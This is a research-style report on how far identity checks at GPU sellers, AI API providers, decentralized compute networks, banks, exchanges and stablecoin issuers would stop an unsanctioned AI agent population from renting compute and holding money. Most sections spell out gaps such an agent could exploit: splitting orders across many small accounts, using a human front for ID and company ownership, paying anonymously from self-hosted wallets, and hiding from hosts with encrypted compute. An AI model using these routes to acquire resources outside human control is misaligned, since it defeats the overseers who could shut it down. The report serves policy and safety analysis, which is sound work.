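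Other hosts combine payment and identity checks in different ways. At Latitude.sh, a customer adds a credit card and then either uploads a government ID or buys $100 of credit. A new account that pays by the hour has a spending limit of $100, which rises to $500 with consistent payments. For a higher limit, the customer has to contact the sales team. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* says, "We use payment information to verify your identity". At Vultr, staff review every request for a higher limit by hand and look for steady use and a good payment record. The request form asks for the size of the organisation, the intended use and a typed signature, none of which proves who the customer is.

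### GPU marketplaces

GPU marketplaces rent out chips that belong to many owners. The renter deals with the marketplace's operator, and the owner of the hardware normally cannot check who is using it.

Runpod customers buy credit in advance, starting at $10. The main limit on a new account is a default spending cap of $80 an hour, which rises automatically with the account's history. A customer who needs a higher limit sooner can explain the intended use to the support team. Runpod accepts cards and cryptocurrency, and offers businesses invoices for transactions above $5,000. Outside processors handle cryptocurrency payments and may require their own KYC check before the first payment.

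A spending limit allows more GPUs when prices are low. Sixteen H200s, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, would fit within a limit of $80 an hour if each cost $5 an hour or less. At $5, running them all day would cost $1,920, or about $36 for each of the 54 sessions. An agent population that had to earn the money for its GPUs might well run out before it reached the limit.

Another marketplace's published steps are to verify an email address, make a payment and deposit a few dollars. The operator leaves most of the checking to whoever handles the payment. Runpod also uses software from Stripe, a payment company, to detect card fraud. Such software looks for stolen cards and customers who later dispute the charge. It would find little wrong with an agent that paid honestly with its own earnings.

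### Resellers

A reseller buys capacity from one or more clouds and sells it under its own name. Nebius, for example, has supplied H200s to Shadeform, which offers GPUs from several clouds through one service. Nebius can check Shadeform thoroughly, but only Shadeform deals directly with the people who rent the machines. Nebius does not have to learn their names unless its contract with Shadeform requires it.

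The reseller's account with the cloud also has a long history and a large quota, so a newcomer who rents through a reseller may avoid the starting limits that the cloud sets for new customers. The reseller may set limits of its own, since it must pay the cloud even if its customer defaults. There is little public evidence on how resellers check customers in practice.

### What prompts a closer look

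Sellers that skip documents at sign-up often reserve the right to ask for them later. ServerAstra, which rents out servers, describes the usual approach in its *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy (KYC, Fraud, Travel Rule)* (2026). It runs automated checks on every account, and manual ones when needed, for mismatched names, addresses or countries, payments that are likely to fail, and signs of abuse such as spam or bot activity. Database Mart, another hosting company, may later ask for a government ID, a partly masked copy of the card, recent payment records or a business licence.

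In *Suspended AWS Account*, a customer reports a similar check at AWS, which suspended an account in 2026 until it had reviewed a government ID and proof of the payment method. The customer had sent both and was still waiting. Such a check can harm an agent more than one at sign-up, because it may stop machines already running.

However, most of these triggers concern fraud and abuse. They could catch an unsanctioned agent that commits fraud to get money or uses a stolen account. But an agent that pays its bills and does quiet freelance work would look much like any other small customer. Once the account is open, bot activity is only weak evidence of such an agent, because honest customers also use software to manage their servers.

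### AI companies that sell access to models

An agent that uses a model through an API needs its account with an AI company more than any other account. Two of the leading AI companies now ask some customers for government ID, which is a stronger check than most GPU sellers use.

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for ID in April 2026. They must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. Persona, an outside company, collects the images. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said that verification "typically takes under five minutes". By August, Anthropic had dropped that estimate and added a check for organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address and a registration number as well as a person's ID.

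Anthropic asks for the check only in "a few use cases": when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks on the platform, or for other safety and legal reasons. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, from the market research firm Forrester, notes that Anthropic has not specified the use cases. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, the privacy policy behind the check covers the consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max. Developers usually buy API access on separate commercial terms, so the original check may have missed many of the accounts that agents would use. The newer check on organisations could reach more of them.

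A person with a passport and a phone can complete the check in five minutes, but an agent has to find someone willing to do it, which could take an hour or never happen.

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization process in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that an organisation had to provide a government ID to unlock advanced models and some other features. OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, allow it to require a check on the business, a person's identity, or both. The business check can include official registration documents and a comparison with company or tax records. Staff cannot manually override the result, so an agent could not persuade them to change it.

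OpenAI also lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try to verify more. This limits the number of verified accounts, since ten accounts require ten people. But customers who fail the check can keep using whatever they already had access to, so an agent that can manage with an older or less capable model may never need to pass. OpenAI also occasionally asks other users for ID and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

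One verified account can serve many agents, up to its usage and budget limits, though the AI company can cut them all off at once. Resellers of model access weaken this control, as GPU resellers do, because the AI company may know only the reseller. Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks also don't affect an agent that uses an open-weight model hosted elsewhere.

### Coverage by class

The table places each class of seller on the ladder of checks. "Published terms" marks entries supported by the sellers' own documents, and "reported practice" marks entries based on accounts from customers or other companies.

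| Class | Usual rung for a new customer | Scale reachable there | Time to approval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clouds, at sign-up | Payment card and phone | Small ordinary servers, usually no GPUs | Minutes to 24 hours at AWS | Published terms for AWS and Microsoft; reported practice for Google |
| Largest clouds, after a quota request | Card and phone, plus account history and a stated use; sometimes ID | Whatever the seller grants | One day to several days; some requests fail | Published terms for the procedure; reported practice for times and refusals |
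| Specialist clouds, self-service | Payment card, sometimes with phone or ID | Up to 32 GPUs at Nebius; less at some others | Minutes | Published terms |
| Specialist clouds, through sales | Review of the organisation, then a contract | Whatever the contract allows | Up to three business days for review at CoreWeave in 2024 | Published terms |
| GPU marketplaces | Email and a payment | $80 an hour at Runpod, or sixteen GPUs at $5 each | Minutes | Published terms; the GPU count is a calculation and the time an estimate |
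| Resellers | Set by each reseller | Up to the reseller's own capacity | Unknown | Inference from how resale works |
| AI companies, before verification | Below government ID | Models and features already open to the account | None for existing access | Published terms for OpenAI |
| AI companies, after verification | Government ID, often with a selfie, or company documents | More capable models, within usage limits | Under five minutes at Anthropic, as stated in June 2026 | Published terms |

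Identity checks are weakest for orders of up to a few dozen GPUs from marketplaces and self-service clouds. These providers often require only a card or another form of payment, and the account can immediately run one or two copies of the largest open-weight model. Checks are equally weak for small ordinary servers from every class of provider, including the largest clouds, so an agent that relies on an AI company's API is likely to face a strong check only at that company.

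Identity checks cover orders of hundreds of GPUs from a single seller much better than smaller orders, because the customer normally has to deal with a sales team, which wants to know who will pay. A population of AI agents could stay below that level by spreading its orders over many small accounts, but each account would need its own payment method and history. No seller can see how many accounts a customer holds elsewhere, so neither the quotas nor the spending limits cap the total across the market.

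## Do decentralized compute networks know who their customers are?

A decentralized compute network matches hardware owners with renters through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and handles payment in tokens. On Akash, one of the best documented of these networks, a renter who pays from a self-hosted wallet doesn't have to give anyone a name. A renter who pays by card goes through a company's website and faces roughly the same checks as on a GPU marketplace. Akash had only a few hundred GPUs on offer in early 2026, so this gap in identity checks adds little to the computing power an unsanctioned agent could already rent elsewhere with a card.

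### How a rental works

An Akash renter starts by writing a short file that describes the program to run, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* sets out the steps that follow:

1. The renter posts the job to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5. This opens an order for around five minutes.
2. Hardware owners run software that reads new orders and bids on them automatically. Bids typically arrive within two minutes.
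3. The renter accepts a bid. This creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the hardware.
4. The renter sends detailed instructions straight to the chosen host, whose machine downloads the program and usually starts it within a minute.
5. The network pays the host from the deposit every six seconds or so, until the renter or the host closes the lease or the money runs out.

The deposit is in ACT, a non-transferable credit worth about a dollar. As Javed explains in *Q1 2026 Report*, the network creates ACT by buying and destroying its own tradable token, AKT. A renter without a card therefore needs AKT first.

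None of these steps requires the host to learn the customer's name, and together they take minutes, compared with days for a quota increase at the largest clouds. Software can also complete every step. Javed describes AkashGuard, a prize-winning hackathon project that checks a developer's services every 30 seconds. When one fails, the program closes it, posts a new job, accepts a bid and waits for the replacement to start, with no human involved.

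On Golem, renters also choose among independent hosts, and Ecosyste.ms' *gc__filterms* describes a tool that helps them avoid hosts that perform badly. io.net is much more centralized. According to its *Overview*, the company runs the login, billing and activity logs, and its servers can relay traffic between the renter and the host's machine.

### Who identifies the renter

Akash's protocol identifies customers only by their wallets. Akash's *Trusted Providers* (2020) describes a network on which "any tenant (with a valid key)" can rent from any host with enough computing power. A key is the secret number that controls a wallet, and a program can generate one instantly.

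Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, knows more about customers who pay by card than about those who use their own wallets. Card customers sign in to its website with an email address or social media login, and the company manages a wallet for them. Customers with their own wallets could once use the same website. Akash's *Console Split* proposed moving them to a separate open-source program that they run themselves, with "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". In *Introducing Console Air*, Beauchamp dated the change to 18 May 2026 and noted that both groups would still reach the same hosts.

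Before the split, card customers accounted for over 85 percent of spending through the website, so most of that money came from people a card issuer had dealt with. This offers little reassurance about unsanctioned agents, because an agent with tokens and no card would be among the remaining customers.

A host can limit its service to a list of approved wallets. Akash's *Reserved Instances* (2024) explains that the list applies to all of a host's machines at once, and that a renter has to contact the host directly to get on it. Hosts use these lists to reserve capacity for a customer, so a host that keeps one probably knows who the customer is. Hosts that bid on every order learn only the renter's wallet address.

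| Party | What it knows about a card customer | What it knows about a wallet customer |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol | Address of a wallet that the company manages | Wallet address |
| The company behind the website | Email or social media login, and a card | Nothing, if the customer runs the software independently |
| The host | Wallet address, and what it can see of the job | The same |
| The seller of the money | The card issuer normally knows the cardholder | An exchange may know who bought the tokens |

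An exchange that checks its customers' identities can identify the person who bought the tokens, but it doesn't know what the tokens were later spent on. If an agent earned its tokens instead of buying them, there may be no buyer for an exchange to identify.

Not every network leaves renters anonymous. io.net can deny service to a customer, according to an assessment by Own Your Mind, and a 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy* lists names, postal addresses and phone numbers among the data it may collect, though collecting a name does not verify it. Since October 2025, anyone who wants to rent a whole physical machine from io.net has had to go through its sales team. MicroDC, a small platform that connects hosts with renters, is far stricter. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require both sides to upload a government ID and pass a liveness check, which tests for a real face on camera. A network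 of independent hardware owners can evidently have strict identity checks when one company controls access to the platform.

### How much computing power the gap exposes

TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports figures for the first quarter of 2026 from Messari, a cryptocurrency research firm. On average, 58 active hosts offered 334 GPUs on Akash, and customers were using 84 of them. Both GPU figures had fallen by more than half in one quarter, from roughly 790 and 200. (Messari puts the share in use at 33.7 percent, although 84 out of 334 is 25 percent.) Around May, AMBCrypto counted 217 available GPUs and 61 hosts. In its review of 2025, Akash claimed average use of 60 percent and more than 1,000 GPUs, which is still a small number.

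If all 250 idle GPUs in Messari's count had been H200s in well-connected servers, they could have run 15 copies of the Kimi K3 model, at sixteen GPUs per copy. At the measured 54 agent sessions per copy, that would have been about 800 sessions. The true number would have been much lower, because hosts also offer weaker chips and their machines are scattered.

Akash's revenue was smaller still, at $253,250 for the quarter, or about $2,800 a day. At $5 per GPU-hour, that would have paid for one and a half copies of Kimi K3. A population with ten copies would have spent nearly seven times as much as all other renters combined. Akash records its leases on a public blockchain, so growth on that scale would have been easy to notice, even if nobody could tell who was behind it.

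Conventional supply is far larger than what decentralized networks offer. Meta planned to own about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, roughly a thousand times as many GPUs as Akash had on offer. Meta bought those for its own use, but the rental market is large too. *Fink Flags Compute Shortage That Decentralized Networks Are Racing to Fill* puts the four biggest cloud companies' planned spending on data centres in 2026 at $725 billion. Nebius lets a new customer rent 32 GPUs at once, so eleven new accounts there could rent more GPUs than all of Akash's hosts offered.

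io.net is harder to size up. It has claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs, but there is no good public figure for how many are data-centre chips or how many are in use. io.net's *Overview* gives some reason for caution: the network accepts Apple's M4 computers, and it stopped rewarding owners of one type of processor after reports that "malicious actors" had tried to add such devices to collect rewards. If even a tenth of the claimed GPUs were top-end chips available to anonymous renters, the gap would be far more serious than Akash's numbers suggest. But io.net's customers have to deal with the company.

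Akash has more room for API-dependent agents and their small servers. In the first quarter of 2026, its hosts offered 11,690 virtual processors, of which 9,270 were idle, enough to give one each to over 9,000 agents. Akash's *Core Concepts* estimates that a basic web application costs $1 to $3 a month. Akash has also courted this kind of customer, and in March 2026 it gained a service that installs the OpenClaw agent framework in one click. But conventional companies rent out small servers just as readily.

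### Scattered machines and unknown hosts

The largest models need GPUs that exchange data very quickly. Eight GPUs in one server can do this, but GPUs in separate servers need a fast link such as InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI data centres. Akash's 2026 development budget, as published by Polkachu, still included money for adding InfiniBand.

Some of the newer supply is even less suitable. Akash's Homenode programme, which opened for sign-ups in early 2026, lets people rent out GPUs in their homes, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. That card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so matching the 1,680 gigabytes that Kimi K3 needs on H200s would take 53 of them, and home internet connections are far too slow for the cards to work as one machine. A small model fits on one card, but an agent built on it would be less capable and might struggle to earn enough to cover its costs.

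Akash is trying to attract better hardware. *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a planned market where customers could reserve servers with eight B300s months ahead. Each of these servers is just large enough for Kimi K3. Certified participants are due to get access in the first quarter of 2027 and the public in the second. If the market succeeds and buyers can use it without identifying themselves, Akash's low ceiling on self-hosted agents will rise.

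Hosts are also less dependable than a large cloud. Akash's *Providers & Leases* advises waiting 15 to 30 minutes when a host goes offline, then moving the job to another, and warns that new hosts have unknown reliability. For a self-hosted agent, moving means loading 1.56 terabytes of weights again. A population of agents spread over many hosts could absorb such losses, so unreliable hosts would be more likely to slow its growth than to stop it.

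A host can read a job as well as stop it. Akash's *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* explains that hosts have physical access to their machines and can inspect the memory. A curious host might discover an unsanctioned agent and report it, and a dishonest one might copy the keys to the agent's wallet and take its money.

Akash began closing this opening in July 2026, when its founder, Osuri, announced in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* an optional feature that uses the processor to encrypt a job's memory so that the host can't read it. Hospitals and companies have good reasons to want this, but it would hide an agent from its host just as well. For now the protection has gaps. Osuri acknowledges that few hosts offer it and that a renter needs separate proof that the encryption is genuine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an attack on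 such hardware that takes $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes of physical access, which a host always has. The host can also still close the lease on an encrypted job.

### What could still be controlled

Overclock Labs could require ID on its website, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some customers. This would cover people who pay by card, who already pass a weak check, but not people who pay from a crypto wallet.

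Hosts are better placed to close the gap because they choose which orders to bid on. A contributor to *Praetor Funding Proposal #92*, a discussion among Akash users, suggests that hosts could block particular wallets, or serve only customers who have passed a KYC check with an organisation the host trusts. An agent could get around a blocklist by creating a new wallet for free, but that wallet wouldn't be on a list of verified customers. A host that serves only verified customers turns away all anonymous business, though, and with three quarters of Akash's GPUs idle, few hosts would want to do that unless others did too.

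Sanctions screening has the same weakness as a blocklist, because the US Treasury's lists include some wallet addresses but will not include a new one. Exchanges can check people who buy tokens, but only if the agent or its helper needs to buy any.

Defenders of open networks argue that a protocol cannot enforce identity checks because its software is public, a wallet can belong to anyone or anything, and no company has to approve a transaction. In *Console Split*, Akash's developers call open access a core property that they must preserve.

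The argument is right about the current software, but people run the network, and many of them are easy to find. Overclock Labs is a company whose executives talk to the press, and its chief financial officer told Bacudo that he signs GPU contracts as both buyer and seller. Token holders can vote to change the protocol, as they did in March 2026, when an upgrade passed with 99.7 percent approval. The hosts own physical machines with electricity bills and internet connections. An official who wanted Akash to check its renters could start by writing to the hosts, since there are only about 60. The American rule proposed in 2024 would probably have covered those in the US.

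The protocol could also support more identity checking than its defenders suggest. Akash has drawn up a plan under which approved auditors would verify hosts and record the results on the blockchain. At every level of verification above the lowest, an auditor would have to know who operates the host, and the highest level would require a business registration. The plan is meant to help renters trust hosts, but a similar system could let hosts see whether an auditor had verified a renter, without publishing the renter's name. The main obstacle is that Akash's developers, hosts and token holders have little reason to want such a system.

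Pressure on hosts works best while there are few of them. Most of Akash's hosts have been data-centre operators, but if Homenode succeeds, regulators would have to deal with private GPU owners in many countries.

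## What identity checks stand between an agent and usable money?

Banks and payment processors in the United States and the European Union verify whoever opens an account, so an agent needs a person or company with real documents to take card payments. There are fewer checks after that. A merchant learns very little about someone who pays by card, and nobody checks who holds a self-hosted cryptocurrency wallet. In 2026, American regulators proposed that companies issuing stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, should identify only the customers who deal with them directly. Issuers can still freeze tokens in the wallets of people they haven't identified.

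An agent has to receive money, hold it and spend it. The law requires identity checks mainly of companies that receive or hold money for others, and much less of sellers that accept it as payment.

### Opening a bank account

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, every bank must have a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for an American is usually a Social Security number. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The law doesn't prescribe a method, so branch staff may check a driving licence, while an online bank may compare the details with a credit bureau's records. A match shows that a person with those details exists, but it is weaker evidence that this person is the applicant, so many online banks also ask for an identity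 document and a selfie.

Most American card issuers are banks, so the same rules cover them. But a bank identifies only the customer who opens the account. If a company orders ten cards for its staff, the bank may know the company well but little about who, or what, is using each card. Banks also don't have to identify the buyer of a gift card that can't be reloaded, which helps explain why some sellers of computing power refuse prepaid cards.

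EU law similarly requires banks, card issuers and payment companies, in normal cases, to verify a customer before the relationship starts, ask what the account is for, and check whether later payments fit that purpose. Member states currently apply these duties through their own laws, with some exemptions for small prepaid products. From 10 July 2027, a single EU regulation will apply directly in every member state.

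A willing helper with a passport can usually meet these demands, often on the same day.

### Naming a company's owners

US banks must also identify the people behind a company account. A 2016 regulation covers everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person who controls it. The bank verifies these people's identities, but it may accept the company's statement that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt that statement. A front company for an agent could therefore name a real person with real documents, and the bank might never learn that this person does not control the company.

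Banks had expected to check such statements against a federal database, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026). From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies and announced that it would delete the information that US persons had already reported. Only certain foreign companies registered in the US must still report, and only their non-American owners, according to *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

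FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must ask companies about their owners. Banks used to have to ask each time a company opened another account. Since February, they have had to ask only when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on its earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). A proposal of 17 November would make this change permanent. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

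WilmerHale welcomes the reduction in repeat checks because asking the same customer the same questions has little value. That is probably right for honest companies, but an agent behind a front company can use one successful check to open several accounts at the same bank. The check therefore delays the agent's growth only until it passes.

The EU has kept its ownership registers. Companies report their owners to a national register, and a bank must report any discrepancy it finds between the register and its own records. This catches careless lies, but not a front person whom the company has named consistently to both the register and the bank.

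### What processors and merchants learn

A business that accepts cards needs a payment processor, such as Stripe, which collects the payments and passes them on. EU processors generally need a licence and must check their customers as banks do. Many American processors fall outside the rules for money transmitters (companies that move money for others), but they still check merchants because the card networks and the processors' banks require it. A processor typically asks for the business's legal name and tax number, its owners' details, and a bank account for payouts. It can hold payouts while it investigates, and new merchants often wait a week or two for their first payout.

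The merchant knows far less about the person paying than the card issuer does. It usually receives a card number, an expiry date, a security code and whatever name and address the payer typed. The issuer approves or declines the payment and may tell the merchant whether the address matches its records, but it does not send the customer's identity documents.

For many online payments, European card issuers must also confirm that the cardholder approves, using two factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. Small payments and later subscription payments are often exempt. A person helping an agent might therefore have to approve the first payment to a cloud company but not the monthly bills that follow.

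### Exchanges and the data that travel with transfers

A cryptocurrency exchange swaps ordinary money for tokens and back. US regulations treat exchanges as money transmitters, which have lighter identity duties than banks. They must register, run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious activity, but they have no general duty to keep a customer identification program and must verify identity only for certain activity. Large exchanges verify nearly all their customers anyway, partly because their own banks expect it. In the EU, exchanges have the same basic duties as banks.

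Exchanges must also pass on identity data. Under the Travel Rule, a financial company that sends a customer's money to another must include details of who is sending it. The American rule starts at $3,000. A six-year-old proposal would have lowered the threshold to $250 for transfers across US borders and, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, applied the requirements to cryptocurrency. Regulators withdrew it in November 2026, leaving the threshold at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. Renting GPUs to run one copy of the Kimi K3 model for a day, at about $1,920 ($5 per GPU-hour), would fall below that threshold. The threshold is less important at most large exchanges, which know who their customers are whatever the amount.

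Since the end of 2024, the EU has required service providers to include identity data with every cryptocurrency transfer between them, whatever the amount. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet they say is theirs, the provider must also check that the customer controls it.

### Wallets that no company opens

The Travel Rule works only when there is a financial company at both ends of a transfer. If an exchange sends tokens to a self-hosted wallet, it may record the address, but no company at the other end knows who holds the wallet. A transfer between two self-hosted wallets involves no exchange.

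In 2020, FinCEN proposed narrowing this gap by requiring banks and exchanges to keep records, verify identities and file reports for some transactions with self-hosted wallets. A later proposal targeted mixing services, which pool many people's coins to hide where each came from. FinCEN (2026) withdrew both proposals on 5 October, citing the administration's "deregulatory agenda".

A stricter EU regulation takes effect in July 2027. It will forbid banks and cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through coins designed for that purpose. Cryptocurrency companies will also have to verify the identity of customers who make even a single transaction below €1,000. But this ban, too, covers only accounts that a company keeps for someone. An agent could still hold tokens in wallet software that leaves the keys with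 the user, though it would have more trouble exchanging them for euros.

### Must stablecoin issuers know who holds their tokens?

An agent can hold stablecoins without a bank and without the price swings of bitcoin. Unlike bitcoin, most stablecoins are run by a company that issues them. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, created the first federal framework for these issuers. It requires approved issuers of payment stablecoins to follow the Bank Secrecy Act and to identify and verify their "account holders". Congress left regulators to decide how far that duty extends.

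In June 2026, FinCEN and four regulators of banks and credit unions set out identity checks for stablecoin issuers in the Federal Register's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). An issuer would have to identify people and companies that deal with it directly in what regulators call the primary market, for example by buying new tokens from it or redeeming tokens for dollars. Owning a token would not by itself make someone the issuer's customer, and the duty would not extend to the secondary market, where tokens pass between other holders and the issuer takes part only through its smart contract, the program on the blockchain that records who owns what.

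The regulators argue that a smart contract doesn't collect the information needed to verify anyone. If every holder counted as a customer, issuers would have to identify users worldwide, which the regulators describe in the joint proposal as "nearly impossible" and potentially crippling for the industry. Many issuers now deal directly with only a few large companies, mostly exchanges, which sell the tokens to everyone else.

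An agent that received stablecoins for its work and spent them on computing power would remain a secondary-market holder, so the issuer would never have to identify it. If the agent redeemed them with the issuer for dollars, the issuer might have to identify it, because the proposal notes that redeeming a token can itself create an account and make the holder a customer. This check is useful only while holders need dollars, and fewer will as more sellers accept stablecoins directly.

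Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, supported the proposal but saw the same weakness. According to Global Relay, he said the framework "does not do enough so far" about illicit finance in the secondary market. Regulators could instead put more of the duty on exchanges and wallet companies. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) notes that a token may pass through several of them before anyone tries to turn it back into dollars. On 17 August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges, although Sanneh reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026) that this raises new questions about stablecoins issued abroad. Even a strict rule for exchanges would not cover a payment between two self-hosted wallets.

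### The power to freeze

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens without knowing who holds them. The smart contract behind a typical stablecoin lets the issuer block an address, so the tokens there cannot move. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, has frozen billions of dollars' worth this way.

The GENIUS Act makes this ability compulsory. The main proposal to implement the Act is *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program*, published in April 2026 by FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the US sanctions lists. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that issuers would have to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions on the secondary market as well as the primary one. They would also have to obey any "lawful order",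 a final order from a federal court or agency to seize, freeze, destroy or stop the transfer of tokens that it identifies with reasonable precision.

Sanctions programs would have to cover both the primary and secondary markets, and an issuer without an effective program could face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. But the duty to report suspicious activity would apply only to the primary market. According to Greenberg Traurig, FinCEN's reason is that an issuer seldom knows enough about a transfer between strangers to judge whether it is suspicious.

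Issuers would thus need the power to freeze tokens held by someone they don't know, but would have no general duty to look for unknown holders who behave oddly. Someone else would have to discover that a wallet belonged to an unauthorized agent and persuade a court or agency to act. The legal ground for a freeze would also be unclear if the agent had earned its money honestly, since the power covers transactions that break the law. The case would be much easier to make if the agent had committed fraud or dealt with a counterparty under sanctions.

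A stablecoin freeze also reaches less of an agent's money than a bank freeze would. A bank knows the account holder's name, which can help investigators find the same person's other accounts. A stablecoin freeze blocks one address, while other copies of the agent may keep money elsewhere. Because the blockchain is public, investigators can trace payments between the addresses, but they have to do so before the money moves on. Tokens without an issuer, such as bitcoin, cannot be frozen this way.

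Few of these rules are final. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act | Approval, reserves and basic duties of issuers | Takes effect on 18 January 2027 |
| Rule by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator | Reserves, redemption, custody and risk management | Final since October 2026; takes effect on 18 January 2027 |
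| FinCEN and OFAC proposal | Money laundering, sanctions and freezing | Comments closed on 9 June 2026; apparently not final |
| Joint identification proposal | Identity of direct customers | Comments closed on 21 August 2026; apparently not final |
| Treasury proposal on exchanges | Liability of exchanges under the Act | Proposed on 17 August 2026 |

The OCC deliberately left money laundering and sanctions out of its October rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). In a June bulletin, *GENIUS Act* (2026), it had proposed separate standards on those subjects for the issuers it supervises. The FinCEN and OFAC proposal would take effect 12 months after a final version, as would the identification proposal, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Leads Govt Agencies in Customer ID Rules for Stablecoin Issuers*. The detailed duties are therefore unlikely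 to bind issuers before December 2027. Until then, FinCEN's existing regulations treat issuers as money transmitters.

### Payment systems built for software agents

Since 2025, several companies have built ways for software to pay without filling in a form made for people. These methods differ mainly in whether the payment can be traced to someone whose identity a bank has checked.

x402, which the exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, asks for the least. An agent requests something from a website, and the server replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request. The seller, or a company called a facilitator, confirms the payment, and the server delivers. The agent needs a funded wallet but no account, and the protocol does not ask who owns the wallet. A facilitator may compare the address with sanctions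 lists.

Stripe began offering machine payments in early 2026. It supports x402 and a protocol it developed with the blockchain company Tempo. The seller has a normal Stripe account, so Stripe has checked the seller's identity. If the buyer is an agent using a card credential, the payment can be traced to a cardholder, but a stablecoin payment may be traceable only to a wallet.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, has users sign a digital "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy, which the merchant can later use to show that the user agreed. AP2 works with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins. The signature proves that whoever controls a certain key gave permission, so the identity behind it is only as reliable as the check by the bank or wallet company that supplied the payment method.

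Visa and Mastercard have built their agent payment schemes on their existing cards. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each one a token, a stand-in for the card number, that works only within limits the cardholder has approved. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests so that merchants can tell it from an unknown bot. Under both schemes, a payment can normally be traced to a cardholder and to the company that enrolled the agent.

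| System | Who stands behind the agent | Do sellers of computing power accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Nobody whom the protocol requires anyone to verify | Some small sellers, mostly for single model requests or web tools |
| Stripe machine payments | A cardholder, or only a wallet | Some sellers of online services |
| AP2 | Whoever the bank or wallet company has checked, if anyone | Little sign of it for GPU rental |
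| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A cardholder and an enrolled agent company | Clouds take the cards, but there is little sign that they take agent credentials at sign-up |

Large cloud providers still expect customers to open an account and add a card or arrange invoices, so none of these systems yet gives an agent quick access to hundreds of GPUs. An agent that relies on a model API could benefit sooner, because it needs no account with an AI company if a reseller of model access takes payment for each request.

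The card schemes contain part of a "know your agent" check, which ties an agent to a person or firm that is responsible for it. The check usually produces a signed credential that the agent presents to each seller. An agent that escapes its operator's control might keep the credential it received beforehand. The check then helps only if the operator notices and cancels the credential, and sellers look for cancellations.

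### One dollar, two routes

Suppose that a customer pays an agent one dollar for a short translation, and the agent spends it on GPU time.

| Step | Is anyone's identity checked? | Who can stop the money? |
|---|---|---|
| **Card route** | | |
| The customer pays by card | The customer's, earlier, by the card issuer | The issuer; the customer can also dispute the charge later |
| A processor collects the payment for the agent's business | The business and its owners, at sign-up | The processor, by holding the payout |
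| The payout reaches a bank account | The account holder and any company owners, at opening | The bank |
| A card on that account pays for GPUs | Usually no new check | The bank, or the GPU seller by closing the account |
| **Stablecoin route** | | |
| The customer buys a stablecoin | The customer's, by an exchange | The exchange |
| The token moves to the agent's self-hosted wallet | No | The issuer, by freezing the address |
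| The wallet pays for GPUs | Sometimes, by the seller's payment company | The issuer, the payment company or the GPU seller |
| The seller changes the token into dollars | The seller's, by an exchange or the issuer | The exchange or the issuer |

When an agent is paid by card, two companies each verify someone acting for it before it can spend anything. The same helper can pass both checks with the same documents, and neither check is repeated for each payment. Fees also take a large share of small payments. At a common American rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, the processor keeps 33 cents of a $1 payment, and the remaining 67 cents buys eight minutes on a GPU that costs $5 an hour.

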